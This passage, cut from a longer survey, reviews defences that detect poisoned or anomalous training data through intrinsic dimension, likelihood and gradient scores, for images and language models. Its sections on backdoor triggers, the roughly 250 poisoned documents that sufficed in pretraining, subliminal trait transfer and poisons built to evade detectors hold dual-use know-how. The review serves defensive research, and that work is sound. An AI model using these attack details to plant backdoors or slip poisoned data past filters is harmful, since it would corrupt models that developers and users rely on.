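where P is the distribution of the normal data and Q that of the anomalies. H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, and KL(Q‖P) measures how much Q differs from P. The result is negative, and the likelihood misleading, when the anomalies are much less spread out than the normal data but otherwise similar. If the features are independent, the deficit can grow in proportion to their number.

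To test this, Kim and colleagues compressed images to fewer components before training. With CIFAR-100 as the training data and house numbers as the anomalies, the AUC rose from 8.4% with 1,024 components to 34.9% with 30. The likelihood was still misleading, so having few features can't be the whole explanation.

Even a table with ten columns can show an extreme form of the paradox if its anomalies cluster in the middle of the normal data. Suppose each feature of a normal record follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and each feature of an anomaly follows one with the same centre and a standard deviation of 0.5. The AUC of the true likelihood is then about 30% with one feature and 2% with ten. The paradox is rare in these 47 tables, which suggests that their anomalies mostly don't cluster this way, but someone could create poisoned records that do.

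The second reason is that columns in a table tend to be less closely related than pixels. Kim and colleagues measure this by dividing the intrinsic dimension by the number of features. The ratio is at most 2% for four standard image collections, but between 39% and 81% for four of the tables. When the ratio is high, the data nearly fill the available space, which leaves less room for one region to be thinner than the rest.

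A likelihood threshold may therefore be enough for most tables, leaving few errors for LID to correct. This fits the regression results of Weerasinghe and colleagues, whose LID-based defence did no better than simpler ones on the two data sets with the fewest features.

The paradox may also matter less for detectors that use representations instead of pixels. Kim and colleagues did not find it in any of ten collections of image and text representations. The flow outperformed six other neural-network methods on nine of the ten collections, although its AUCs ranged from 50.1% for film reviews to 95.3% for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 representations had an estimated dimension of 23 out of 512, compared with 11 out of 3,072 for the raw images.

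### Adding dimension to a classifier's confidence

LID can also supplement a score that isn't based on likelihood. Udayangani, Erfani and Leckie (2025) did this in *SupLID* for segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. Their network was trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes with 19 classes such as road, car and pedestrian. The task was to find objects outside those classes, such as an animal or a lost box on the road.

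The usual approach relies on the network's confidence. One such measure, the energy score, combines the network's scores for all the classes. But a network can be confident about an object it has never seen, so SupLID multiplies the confidence by a score based on LID:

1. Divide the image into patches of about 200 similar, adjacent pixels.
2. For each class, keep the 400 patches from the training images with the lowest LIDs as references.
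3. Multiply each reference's representation by its own LID.
4. Estimate the LID of each new patch from its distances to these altered references, and multiply it by the patch's average confidence. A low product suggests an unfamiliar object.

The third step reverses the usual direction. Udayangani and colleagues intend it to turn the references into a region that resembles unfamiliar content, where familiar patches have the higher LIDs. The reasoning is loose, but the step raised the average AUC of LID alone from 80.9% to 85.5%.

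The table shows how much each part added, averaged over five benchmarks. The false positive rate is the share of ordinary pixels flagged when the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

| Score | AUC | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 88.4% | 40.3% |
| Energy, averaged over patches | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| With distance to neighbours instead of LID | 89.7% | 38.9% |
| With LID, random references | 90.8% | 35.5% |
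| SupLID | 91.6% | 33.3% |
| LID with altered references, without energy | 85.5% | 50.2% |

LID alone was weaker than energy, but combining the two worked better than energy alone. The third row is the most informative because it replaces LID with plain distance and keeps the rest of the method. LID accounts for nearly two of the three AUC points that SupLID gained. This is better evidence for LID than the CLIP experiments provided.

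The results varied between benchmarks. On a hidden test set of unusual objects in varied settings, the false positive rate fell from 73.0% to 35.5%. On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, which shows real obstacles on roads, it rose from 41.8% to 50.1%. SupLID also added little to RPL, a network retrained to detect unfamiliar objects. On one benchmark, RPL's AUC rose only from 98.1% to 98.2%.

Kamkari, Kim, Udayangani and their colleagues all used models trained on clean data to score new inputs. The models had never seen the unfamiliar examples, so the results don't show what would happen if those examples were in the training set. Research on memorisation comes closer to answering that question because it examines images the model was trained on.

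### Copied training images

Image generators sometimes reproduce training images almost exactly. In *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models*, Ross, Kamkari and colleagues (2024) describe this as happening where the surface a model has learned has too few dimensions. If the surface has dimension zero at an image, the model can only copy that image. If the dimension is low but above zero, the model may be able to change a few things, such as the colour of a product, while repeating the layout.

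The idea has a precedent in *Latent Geometry and Memorization in Generative Models* (2017), which measured how many independent ways a generator could vary its output around 1,000 training examples. The number was at most about 14 for both a well-trained network and an overfitted one, but the overfitted network's variation was concentrated in fewer directions.

Ross and colleagues distinguish two causes by comparing the model's LID at an image with the true LID of the data there:

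- **Overfitting:** the model's LID is lower than the true one. The real data vary around this image, but the model has failed to learn how.
- **The data themselves:** both LIDs are low, and the model is accurate. A caption that names a famous artwork, for example, leaves little room for variation.

Duplicates belong to the second group. Ross and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a data source can produce exact duplicates only at points where its true LID is zero. This is because an exact repeat can occur only if a single point has positive probability, and such a point has dimension zero. Near-duplicates give a low LID that is above zero. Even a perfect model of the collection would copy duplicates, so the remedy is to remove them from the data rather than to improve training.

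This classification depends on what counts as the true distribution. Suppose an attacker adds 200 copies of one image to a collection of photographs. A model that reproduces that image is accurate if judged against the collection, but has learned something false if judged against the process that produced the other photographs. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences*, take the second view and don't count duplication as a natural property of the data. Their view suits the search for anomalous examples better.

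### How well low dimension identifies copies

To test their account on real images, Ross and colleagues generated 50,000 images from each of two models trained on CIFAR-10. They found the training image closest to each one and labelled the likely copies by hand. Copies generally had lower local intrinsic dimensions (LIDs) than other generated images.

The two causes also appeared to differ as expected. Exact copies matched training images that had low LIDs according to local PCA, which suggests that the data was the cause. Partial copies from the diffusion model had low LIDs even though the matching training images had ordinary ones, which suggests overfitting. Local PCA is unreliable in high dimensions, so this distinction is less certain than the overall link between copying and low LID.

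They also used FLIPD to score 86 training images that Stable Diffusion is known to copy, along with about 4,250 other images. The copied images tended to have lower LIDs, and FLIPD didn't need their captions. A simpler measure, which compares the model's denoising step with and without the caption, appeared to separate the groups better but requires the caption. No method could estimate the true LID for images this large, so the test couldn't distinguish overfitting from duplication.

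Simple images are the main source of false alarms. A picture with a plain background has a low local intrinsic dimension (LID) whether or not the model copied it. Osada controlled for this by comparing copied and original images with similar compressed sizes, all generated by a CIFAR-10 diffusion model. LID from Hessian spectral filtering still separated the two groups with an AUC of 99.87%, so simplicity can't explain the whole signal, at least for small images and near-exact copies.

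Two images can also have the same LID even when the model copied much more of one than the other. Kim and Lee imagine two pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, each with an LID of 64. In the first, the 64 ways to vary affect the whole picture, changing an object's shape, pose or lighting. In the second, they affect only one patch of 8 by 8 pixels, and the remaining 4,032 pixels are fixed copies of a training image.

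Their method therefore scores each pixel separately by how sharply the log density curves when that pixel changes. Sharp curvature means that the model allows the pixel to vary very little. A black background also scores highly if the caption specifies one, so they subtract the curvature from a model that fits the data less closely, such as the same model without the caption or a less-trained version. The remaining curvature should come from overfitting. On Stable Diffusion, the result matched hand-marked copied regions better than an earlier method based on the network's attention did.

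### When the model has trained on the unfamiliar examples

Suppose house numbers make up 0.1% of a training set of photographs. A well-trained model should then generate house numbers about 0.1% of the time. Likelihood would be misleading here, as it was for the wire, which held 0.1% of the probability but had ten times the sheet's density. A low LID would again flag the house numbers, but only because they are simple, and it would also flag clean photographs of aeroplanes against an empty sky.

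If the contamination is more complex than the clean data, likelihood should work. If 99.9% of the probability is on the wire and 0.1% is on the sheet, the density on the sheet is about ten million times lower than on the wire. In theory, then, the two-threshold rule could still work on contaminated data if the model learns the mixture accurately.

If the model memorises a few complex anomalies, their local intrinsic dimensions (LIDs) fall towards zero and their likelihoods rise. A likelihood threshold that would have caught them early in training might then miss them, while an LID threshold might start to catch them. Which score is more useful would depend on how long the model had trained and how many similar anomalies there were.

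Ross and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 100 points drawn from a distribution that combined a circle with a single repeated point at its centre. By chance, one point on the circle was far from the others. The model produced near-copies of that point, and its estimated LID there was about zero, although the true value was one. The model also copied the point at the centre, where the true LID was zero.

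Neighbour-based estimates of local intrinsic dimension (LID) tend to be high for isolated points. An isolated training point can therefore have a high LID when measured from its neighbours but an LID near zero when measured from a model that has memorised it. Anyone who switches estimators may have to change whether the detector flags high or low values.

The isolated point was also clean. It came from the same circle as its neighbours and was merely rare, so removing points with low LID would have deleted a good example. The 86 images from Stable Diffusion are also a limited test of data cleaning. Ross and colleagues chose them because the model copies them, but being copied doesn't make an image anomalous, and an image with a false caption may never be copied.

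A more direct test would add known quantities of house-number images to CIFAR-10, train a diffusion model on the mixture, and track the LIDs of both groups during training. Repeating it with CIFAR-100 images in place of the house numbers would show whether LID still distinguishes the groups when the anomalies are no simpler than the clean data.

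## Do these signals work on language-model training data?

An image is usually a single point in the spaces described so far, but a passage of text can be one point or many. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a vector for each token at every layer. The vectors from one passage form a cloud with its own dimension. One can also represent the whole passage by a single vector, often that of its last token, and estimate its LID from the vectors of other passages. This LID corresponds to the LID of an image, but the dimension of the cloud does not. GradSentry, the closest direct test on training data, instead measures the dimension of an example's gradient.

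### Within a passage or between passages

In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of cloud on 2,244 long passages, mostly using Llama 3 8B. The token vectors within a passage typically had a dimension of around 10, while a collection of last-token vectors had a dimension of around 40. Shuffling the tokens raised the first dimension and lowered the second, so a scrambled document could look unusually complex by one measure and unusually simple by the other.

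The signal also depends on the type of damage. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Perturbations Propagate* that heavy typing errors lowered the dimension within a passage in the early layers of GPT-2, while replacing tokens at random raised it. Someone looking for corrupted documents would therefore have to check for both unusually low and unusually high dimensions.

Much of the signal may reflect how predictable the text is. Viswanathan and colleagues found that passages with higher intrinsic dimension also had higher average surprisal, which measures how unlikely the model considered each token given the ones before it. The rank correlation was about 0.7 for one model, OPT-6.7B. They partly explain this with a simplified case in which every possible next-token distribution in *D* dimensions is equally likely. The average entropy is then about ln *D* − 0.42 for large *D*, so uncertainty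 grows with dimension. Any language model can calculate surprisal directly, without a neighbour search, so a dimension-based filter would be useful only if it found something that surprisal misses.

The measurements also depend on choices unrelated to the passage. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) notes that estimates are sensitive to the model that produces the vectors, and that different estimators are not directly comparable. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that the instruction given to an embedding model changes the intrinsic dimension of its output. It is also unclear whether token vectors lie on a manifold at all.

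### Screening prompts

Researchers have mostly used these quantities to screen prompts sent to a finished model. Viswanathan and colleagues calculated the dimension within each prompt at every layer of Llama 3 8B and trained a logistic regression to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones. The table compares its accuracy with that of a similar classifier, which uses the uncertainty of the model's predictions at each layer, and that of Llama Guard 3, a language model trained as a safety filter. Half the prompts were malicious, so guessing would give 50%.

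| Collection of prompts | Llama Guard 3 | Prediction uncertainty | Dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 64% | 96% | 94% |
| Jailbreak | 53% | 65% | 92% |
| Attack | 80% | 98% | 90% |

The classifier based on dimension did better than the safety filter on all three collections, but prediction uncertainty did better still on two of them. These prompts had 500 to 1,000 tokens. On prompts of 100 to 200 tokens, the dimension-based classifier's accuracy fell to between 60% and 89%, because fewer points give a noisier estimate of dimension. The "Attack" result is also weakened by its harmless examples, which came from the Pile, a general text collection, so the classifier may have learned to tell prompts from ordinary documents.

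In *CurvaLID*, Yung, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the LID of each prompt's vector among the vectors of other prompts. They first tried LID for single tokens but found it uninformative, because a token's nearest neighbours were often common words such as "the". They therefore trained a small network to recognise which of several harmless collections a prompt came from, and used its last hidden layer to represent each prompt as one vector.

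Their LID estimate uses only two distances, the average distance μ to the *k* nearest neighbours and the distance *w* to the farthest of them. If the neighbours are spread evenly through a *d*-dimensional ball, μ is *d*/(*d* + 1) times *w*, which gives *d* = μ/(*w* − μ). Yung and colleagues multiply this by *k*, which doesn't affect the ranking.

They combine LID with a measure of how sharply the text turns from one word to the next:

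curvature = θ / (1/‖u‖ + 1/‖v‖)

where u and v are the vectors of two consecutive words and θ is the angle between them. A classifier trained on both measures detected about 99% of adversarial prompts. Like the classifier of Viswanathan and colleagues, it learned from labelled attacks and never examined the data used to train a language model.

### Scoring each example by its gradient

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, filter the examples used for fine-tuning, the stage in which a developer trains an existing language model further on a smaller set of questions and answers. For each example, they calculate the gradient of the output layer, which turns the model's last hidden vectors into scores for each possible next token. This gradient is a matrix, and its singular values σ₁, σ₂, … describe how strongly it acts along each of its main directions. GradSentry keeps one eighth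 of the rows and columns to save time, takes the 16 largest singular values, and divides each by their sum to get shares p₁, …, p₁₆. The score is

H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ / ln 16

H is 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. The effective number of directions is 16 to the power H, so an H of 0.7 means about seven directions. Bathula and Joshi used a similar entropy to look for wrong labels, but they calculated it from the gradients of many examples together.

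Zhao and colleagues expect poisoned examples to have high scores because the model has to learn both the normal task and the link between the trigger and the attacker's output from each one. They tested this with Llama-2-7B on four question-answering data sets, poisoning 10% of each. The triggers were rare words, a fixed sentence, words placed in several parts of the prompt, or a rewrite of the whole prompt in the style of the Bible. Every poisoned answer ended with an invitation to click a malicious link.

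Without a defence, the attack success rate was between 50% and 99.5%. GradSentry caught every poisoned example in all 16 tests and reduced the success rate after fine-tuning to zero. The table compares GradSentry on the rare-word attack with CUBE, which clusters the model's representations, and GraCeFul, which clusters gradients. Each entry gives the share of poisoned examples caught, then the approximate share of clean examples deleted, calculated from the published scores.

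| Data set | CUBE | GraCeFul | GradSentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 100% / 20% | 88.5% / 0% | 100% / 9% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% / 34% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0.04% |
| CoQA | 100% / 44% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0.1% |
| NQ | 100% / 9% | 99.4% / 0% | 100% / 0.6% |

GradSentry clearly beats methods that cluster representations, which delete far more clean data. Its advantage over methods that cluster gradients, such as GraCeFul, is less clear. GraCeFul missed about 39 of the 340 poisoned examples in WebQA, but the attack success rate was still zero, and it deleted no clean examples.

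GradSentry has a stronger case at unusual poisoning rates. Clustering needs enough poisoned examples to form a group, and it can mistake the poisoned group for the clean one when most of the data are poisoned. GradSentry scores each example independently, so similar poisoned examples can't make one another look normal. It caught all the poisoned examples at every rate tested from 1% to 90%. When nothing was poisoned, it kept 97% of the data on average, compared with 79% for GraCeFul and 73% for CUBE.

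However, the cut-off still depends on the rest of the data. GradSentry plots the distribution of scores and places the cut-off in the valley between the clean and poisoned peaks. If there are too few poisoned examples to form a second peak, it uses a fixed cut-off of 0.7. The best cut-off was around 0.70 for some models and 0.80 for others, so the fixed value could delete many clean examples from some data sets.

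### Long answers or backdoors?

GradSentry may be detecting something simpler than a backdoor. The gradient of the output layer is a sum with one term per token:

Σₜ (pₜ − eₜ)·hₜᵀ

Here hₜ is the hidden vector at position t, pₜ is the list of predicted probabilities, and eₜ has a 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. Each term acts along a single direction. If the training loss covers only the answer, a one-token answer gives a score of zero, and every further token can add a direction. Answers in these data sets are often a name or a short phrase, while every poisoned answer has an extra phrase at the end. The extra length alone could therefore raise the score.

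The tests don't rule this out, because all four attacks added the same phrase. A more informative test would replace one short answer with another, such as "Paris" with "Rome", so that clean and poisoned answers had the same length. Testing GradSentry on clean data with long answers would also help.

Zhao and colleagues tried to evade their own filter, GradSentry, by adding harmless sentences to the prompt and keeping 50% or 70% of the correct answer before the malicious phrase. GradSentry still caught every poisoned example, but the malicious phrase itself was unchanged. The researchers note that an attacker could instead search directly for poisoned text with a low score, and leave that test to future work.

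The choice of layer also matters. At a middle layer, the automatic cut-off flagged nearly every example, clean or poisoned, although the best possible cut-off would have separated the two groups well.

### Comparing passages with one another

Other filters for fine-tuning data compare examples with each other. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) uses a reference model to pick out suspicious examples, then clusters their responses by the words they contain. Poisoned responses form tight groups because they serve the same malicious purpose, while clean responses are more varied. The method uses this grouping, which can also lower LID, as its signal.

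These signals help only if the attacker's outputs are similar to one another. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) tested existing anomaly detectors on a dataset in which about 2% of the examples were poisoned and resembled ordinary user contributions. Even the best detector missed most of the poisoned examples.

Density estimates can also fail when a data set is too small. *Geometric Filtering of LLM-Generated Samples for Few-Shot Text Classification* (2026) describes filters for synthetic training examples, for classes with as few as ten real examples. The local outlier factor was set to use 20 neighbours, but only nine were available, so its density estimates were meaningless. Keeping the synthetic examples closest to a real one worked better than any combination of criteria. Adding cosine similarity could not help, because it ranks vectors of length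 1 in the same order as distance does, since the squared distance is 2(1 − cosine similarity).

### How few documents an attacker needs

Fine-tuning sets have thousands of examples, but a corpus for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, can contain hundreds of millions of documents. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of a geometric filter on a pretraining corpus. Zhao and colleagues say that applying GradSentry to pretraining needs further investigation.

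The poisoning rate would be far lower in language-model training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

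The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. The table shows their share of the training text, assuming the standard amount of about 20 training tokens per model parameter.

| Model parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share | One poisoned token in every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 95,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 330,000 |
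| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 620,000 |

If the same number of documents were enough for a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, only one token in 24 million would be poisoned. This is an extrapolation, since the largest model Souly and colleagues tested had 13 billion parameters. They also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In fine-tuning, the attack's success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

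If the documents in the largest corpus are all about as long as the poisoned ones, the corpus contains about 155 million documents. GradSentry's histogram would then have no visible second peak, and even at its lowest false positive rate on clean data, 0.06%, GradSentry would delete about 370 clean documents for each poisoned one.

Neighbour-based scores would again depend on whether the user searched for neighbours within random batches or across the full corpus. A random batch of 2,048 documents would contain a poisoned one about 0.3% of the time. In a full search, all 20 of a poisoned document's nearest neighbours could be among the other 249 poisoned documents.

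A filter can be useful even if it misses some poisoned documents. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) points out that such small numbers work only if the documents survive developers' existing data cleaning. An attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents to survive must plant 2,500 if the filter catches 90% of them, or 25,000 if it catches 99%. Planting that many would be hard for someone who can edit only a few web pages, but 25,000 documents would still be only about 0.016% of the largest corpus.

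The gibberish documents would probably be easy to find. Each contains at least 400 randomly chosen tokens, and Viswanathan and colleagues found that replacing even 10% of a passage's words at random raises its dimension. Surprisal should reveal them too. But Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German, and there is no obvious reason for fluent German text to have an unusual dimension.

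### When no single example looks wrong

All of these filters assume that an anomalous example can be identified from its own features. Subliminal learning (Cloud et al., 2025) may be an exception. In the usual experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026), researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers and fine-tune a "student" copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. In some cases, the student then answers "cat" much more often than before when asked about its favourite animal.

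Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the student and teacher started from the same model, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs, whatever their content, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theorem.

Averaging thousands of examples could reveal a shift of this kind that is too small to detect in any one of them. Suppose the teacher's preference shifts each example's gradient by 0.05 along some direction, and ordinary examples vary along that direction with a standard deviation of 1. Even a detector that knew the direction would have an AUC of only about 51% on single examples. But the average of 10,000 examples has a standard deviation of 0.01, so the shift would be five standard deviations. Averaging would not help GradSentry, because its score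 measures how many directions a gradient has, not where they point. If the teacher wrote the whole data set, a neighbour-based method would also have no clean majority to use.

Checking the content doesn't solve the problem either. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model with a favourite animal paraphrased ordinary text, and strict checks removed unfaithful paraphrases. A student model trained on the remaining paraphrases still showed a stronger preference for dolphins, by 19 percentage points when the text had nothing to do with them and by 18 points when the text contradicted the preference.

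Egan and colleagues look for the hidden trait by comparing whole data sets. They have the same teacher generate several data sets for different tasks, fine-tune a separate copy of the original model on each, and record how the weights change. The trait should change the weights in much the same way every time, while the skills needed for each task vary. Their estimate of the trait's direction is proportional to

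S⁻¹·Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average change in the weights and S is the covariance matrix of the changes across data sets. Suppose the trait's average change is 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a skill's is 10 with a standard deviation of 5. If the two are uncorrelated, dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and 0.4 for the skill. This resembles the whitening in SPECTRE, which also stops large natural variation from hiding a small, consistent shift.

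With data for seven new tasks, the method recovered animal preferences without anyone specifying what to look for, and removing the direction it found suppressed them with almost no loss of skill. But it needs several data sets from the same teacher, and it always returns a direction, even when there is no hidden trait. The user has to amplify the direction and see how the model's behaviour changes. The method also doesn't identify which examples to delete.

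Auditing the student model after training also has limits. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports AUCs above 99% for traits tied to a single word or token, but the same audit could not detect a behaviour carried in the body of the network.

It is unclear how often subliminal learning happens outside such experiments. Nief and colleagues found it only when they fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model, not when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. In one test, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 9% to 50% when they used the same system prompt in training and testing, but only to 13% when they removed it for testing. They tested models with public weights. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's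 models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

A trait can even spread without any text from the teacher. In Kim and Choi's *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student writes its own texts and a judge model with a hidden trait scores them. The student can acquire the trait from how the judge ranks each text against the student's other attempts. The transfer disappeared when Kim and Choi removed only the difference in rewards between judges, so a filter that examined only the texts would miss the cause.

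## Which assumptions about the data fail, and what happens then?

Most of these detectors assume that clean data have a regular shape and that anomalous examples don't fit it. Both assumptions fail to some extent on real data.

### One smooth manifold

Photographs seem to have far fewer dimensions than pixels. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) applied the maximum likelihood estimator to seven image collections. With 20 neighbours, the estimates were 13 for MNIST, 26 for CIFAR-10 and 43 for ImageNet, whose images each have 150,528 pixel values. With three neighbours, they were 7, 13 and 26. As a check, the team made pictures of dogs using a generator with only ten free inputs, and the estimates were around ten.

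An intrinsic dimension estimator returns a number for any set of points, so a low estimate doesn't show that the data lie on one manifold. Different estimators also give different results for the same real data set. Das and colleagues conclude that either the manifold hypothesis is wrong or some estimators are biased.

*Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, Caterini and colleagues, 2022) argues that images lie on several separate manifolds of different dimensions, roughly one for each class. A single connected manifold can't describe such data because it has the same dimension everywhere. The manifolds are separate because a handwritten 2 can change gradually into any other 2 while remaining a 2, but to become an 8 it must pass through shapes that are neither digit.

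To test this, they used generative models that transform random noise smoothly into images. They proved that such a model can produce only one connected shape. If the data are in separate pieces, a separate model for each class should therefore do better than one model using the same amount of computation. On CIFAR-10, splitting by class reduced a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images from 146.7 to 133.3. Splitting the images into random groups instead raised it to 154.7. Splitting by class also helped on MNIST and on clothing pictures. It worsened results on CIFAR-100, perhaps because each class has few images, and on SVHN random groups did at least as well.

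The estimated dimension differed between classes in five of six collections, with SVHN again the exception. The differences were larger than those between random samples of the same class.

Brown and colleagues also built an extreme case by combining two sets of 64,000 generated golden retriever images. The first set had 120 free inputs and an estimated dimension of 22, and the second had one free input and an estimated dimension of 3. The estimate for the combined data was only 5, because this version of the estimator averages the inverses of the local estimates and then inverts the result, which gives 2/(1/22 + 1/3), or about 5.3. A detector that treated 5 as normal and flagged much higher values would flag nearly all of the first set, which is half the data and entirely clean.

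Smaller differences cause the same problem. Suppose a dataset has ten clean classes of equal size, nine with an LID of 10 and one with an LID of 20. Assume the estimates within each class are normally distributed, with the spread given by Levina and Bickel's approximation for 20 neighbours. Deleting the 10% of examples with the highest estimates then removes about 84% of the class with the higher LID and 2% of the others.

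The model may need those examples more than most. On CIFAR-100, Brown and colleagues found that classes with higher intrinsic dimension tended to be harder to classify, although the correlation was weak (about −0.24 to −0.27). Pope and colleagues found that networks need more examples to learn data with higher intrinsic dimension.

The usual remedy is to compare each example with its own class or with its neighbours, as N-LID and DAO do. Comparing within a class requires mostly correct labels. It also works less well if dimension varies within the class, which Brown and colleagues don't rule out.

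These measurements used pixels, whereas most detectors use representations. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) argue that standard estimators don't track a representation's true dimension. Most network layers can stretch distances by at most some fixed factor L. Every point within distance r of an example before the layer is therefore within distance Lr of it afterward, so the ball of radius Lr after the layer holds at least as much of the data as the ball of radius r before it. Since this holds as r shrinks to zero, the layer can't raise the dimension. Yet the estimates commonly rise through a network's early layers. Schulte and Rügamer found this in three language models, and in an image network even when they looked at each class separately.

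Their proof concerns infinitely small neighbourhoods, which no detector uses. Suppose the data lie on a strip 1 unit long and 0.001 wide. An estimator whose neighbourhoods are 0.05 across will give the strip a dimension of about 1. If a layer widens the strip a thousandfold, the estimate will rise to about 2, although the true dimension was 2 all along. The estimate still describes the neighbourhood at that scale, and it may still differ between clean and anomalous examples. But its usefulness as an anomaly score has to be tested, because we can't infer from the dimension of the underlying surface which examples will score high.

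Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested the manifold hypothesis directly for language models in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*. They studied the fixed vectors that represent each token before the model takes context into account. Around each token, they counted the other tokens within a growing radius. On a smooth manifold, a plot of the log count against the log radius is roughly a straight line whose slope is the dimension, so a significant change in slope is evidence against a smooth manifold near that token.

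| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Tokens that fail the test | Median dimension, small radius | Median dimension, larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 108 | 5 |

Only about one token in a thousand fails the test, but passing it is not evidence of a smooth surface. A token can also fail because the surface is smooth but sharply curved. The variation in dimension is better evidence against a single manifold. In GPT-2, a quarter of the small-radius dimension estimates were 20 or less and a quarter were 531 or more.

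The last two columns matter most for finding anomalies. If the dimension around a token can fall from hundreds to about ten as the radius grows, the ranking of examples may depend heavily on the number of neighbours. But these vectors represent single tokens, and nobody has shown that vectors for whole passages behave the same way. LID and k-distance can both still work on data that fail the test, because Houle's definition of LID doesn't require a manifold and k-distance doesn't involve dimension.

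### Clean examples that look unusual

A clean example from a rare group can look just like an anomaly. Suppose a training set has 5,000 images in one class and 50 in each of nine others. A random batch of 100 contains, on average, less than one image from any given small class. A clean image from that class will often be the only one of its class in the batch, so it may look as isolated as a rare poisoned image.

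A high intrinsic dimension is also ambiguous, because it could be a reason to give a class more weight in training or to delete it. *Intrinsic Dimensionality as a Model-Free Measure of Class Imbalance* (2025) proposes weighting classes by their dimension, because classes with a high dimension need more examples, but it warns that a class made up mostly of noise will also have a high estimate.

In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how well detectors find poisoned images when classes differ in size. They shrank nine of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and planted backdoors that made a model assign images from the small classes to the large one. Each entry in the table gives the share of poisoned images caught, then the share of clean images flagged, both averaged over their ten attacks.

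| Detector | Largest class 2 times as large | Largest class 100 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 42.6% / 6.5% | 24.0% / 7.6% |
| Activation clustering | 37.0% / 18.4% | 14.8% / 2.3% |
| TED | 88.0% / 12.3% | 59.9% / 18.5% |
| RPP | 91.2% / 10.8% | 71.3% / 13.2% |

All four detectors caught fewer poisoned images when the imbalance was greater. Lin and colleagues explain that many detectors rely on clusters, class statistics or a single threshold, and that the largest class dominates all of these. A detector can also maintain its catch rate by flagging almost everything. On MNIST, the detector SCALE-UP caught every poisoned image at an imbalance of 100, but it also flagged 84.3% of the clean images, compared with 17.5% at an imbalance of 2.

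Imbalance also helps the attacker. With the same number of poisoned images, the attack success rate rose as the imbalance grew. In one test, a poisoning rate of 0.3% was enough for a success rate above 95%.

The false positive rates in the table may hide much larger losses in the small classes. If the largest class keeps its 5,000 images, an imbalance of 100 leaves 50 images in each of the other nine, or 450 in total. Flagging 7.6% of all the clean images would remove about 410. If those were all in the nine small classes, these classes would lose over 90% of their images. Lin and colleagues don't report false positives by class, so the actual distribution is unknown.

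RPP, the paper's own method, scores each image separately and uses neither distance nor dimension. It trains a network briefly on the suspect data, adds random noise to each image and measures how much the predicted probabilities change. They change less for images with a trigger, because the trigger still determines the answer. RPP sets its cutoff at roughly the 5th percentile of the scores from 100 clean images.

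In theory, this limits the false positive rate to 5% + 1/101, or about 6%, but the measured rates averaged 10.8% and 13.2%. One plausible reason is that the network has trained on the suspect images but not on the 100 clean ones, so its predictions are steadier for suspect images even when those images are clean. The limit also applies only to the average over all images. With an imbalance of 100, a representative sample of 100 clean images would include only about eight from the nine small classes combined, so the limit barely constrains how often RPP flags images from those classes. A separate threshold for each class would solve this, but it would require clean examples of every class.

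### Poisons that blend in

Detectors that use a network's representations work only if poisoned examples lie somewhere different from clean ones, and an attacker can reduce that difference. Yang and colleagues describe an attack, published by Qi and colleagues in 2023, that makes poisoned images harder to separate from clean ones in the network's representation.

Attackers can make poisoned images much harder to detect by moving them closer to the clean average. If poisoned images are five standard deviations from that average in the direction that best separates the two groups, a threshold that flags 1% of clean images catches 99.6% of the poisoned ones. If the attacker cuts the distance to one standard deviation, the same threshold catches about 9%.

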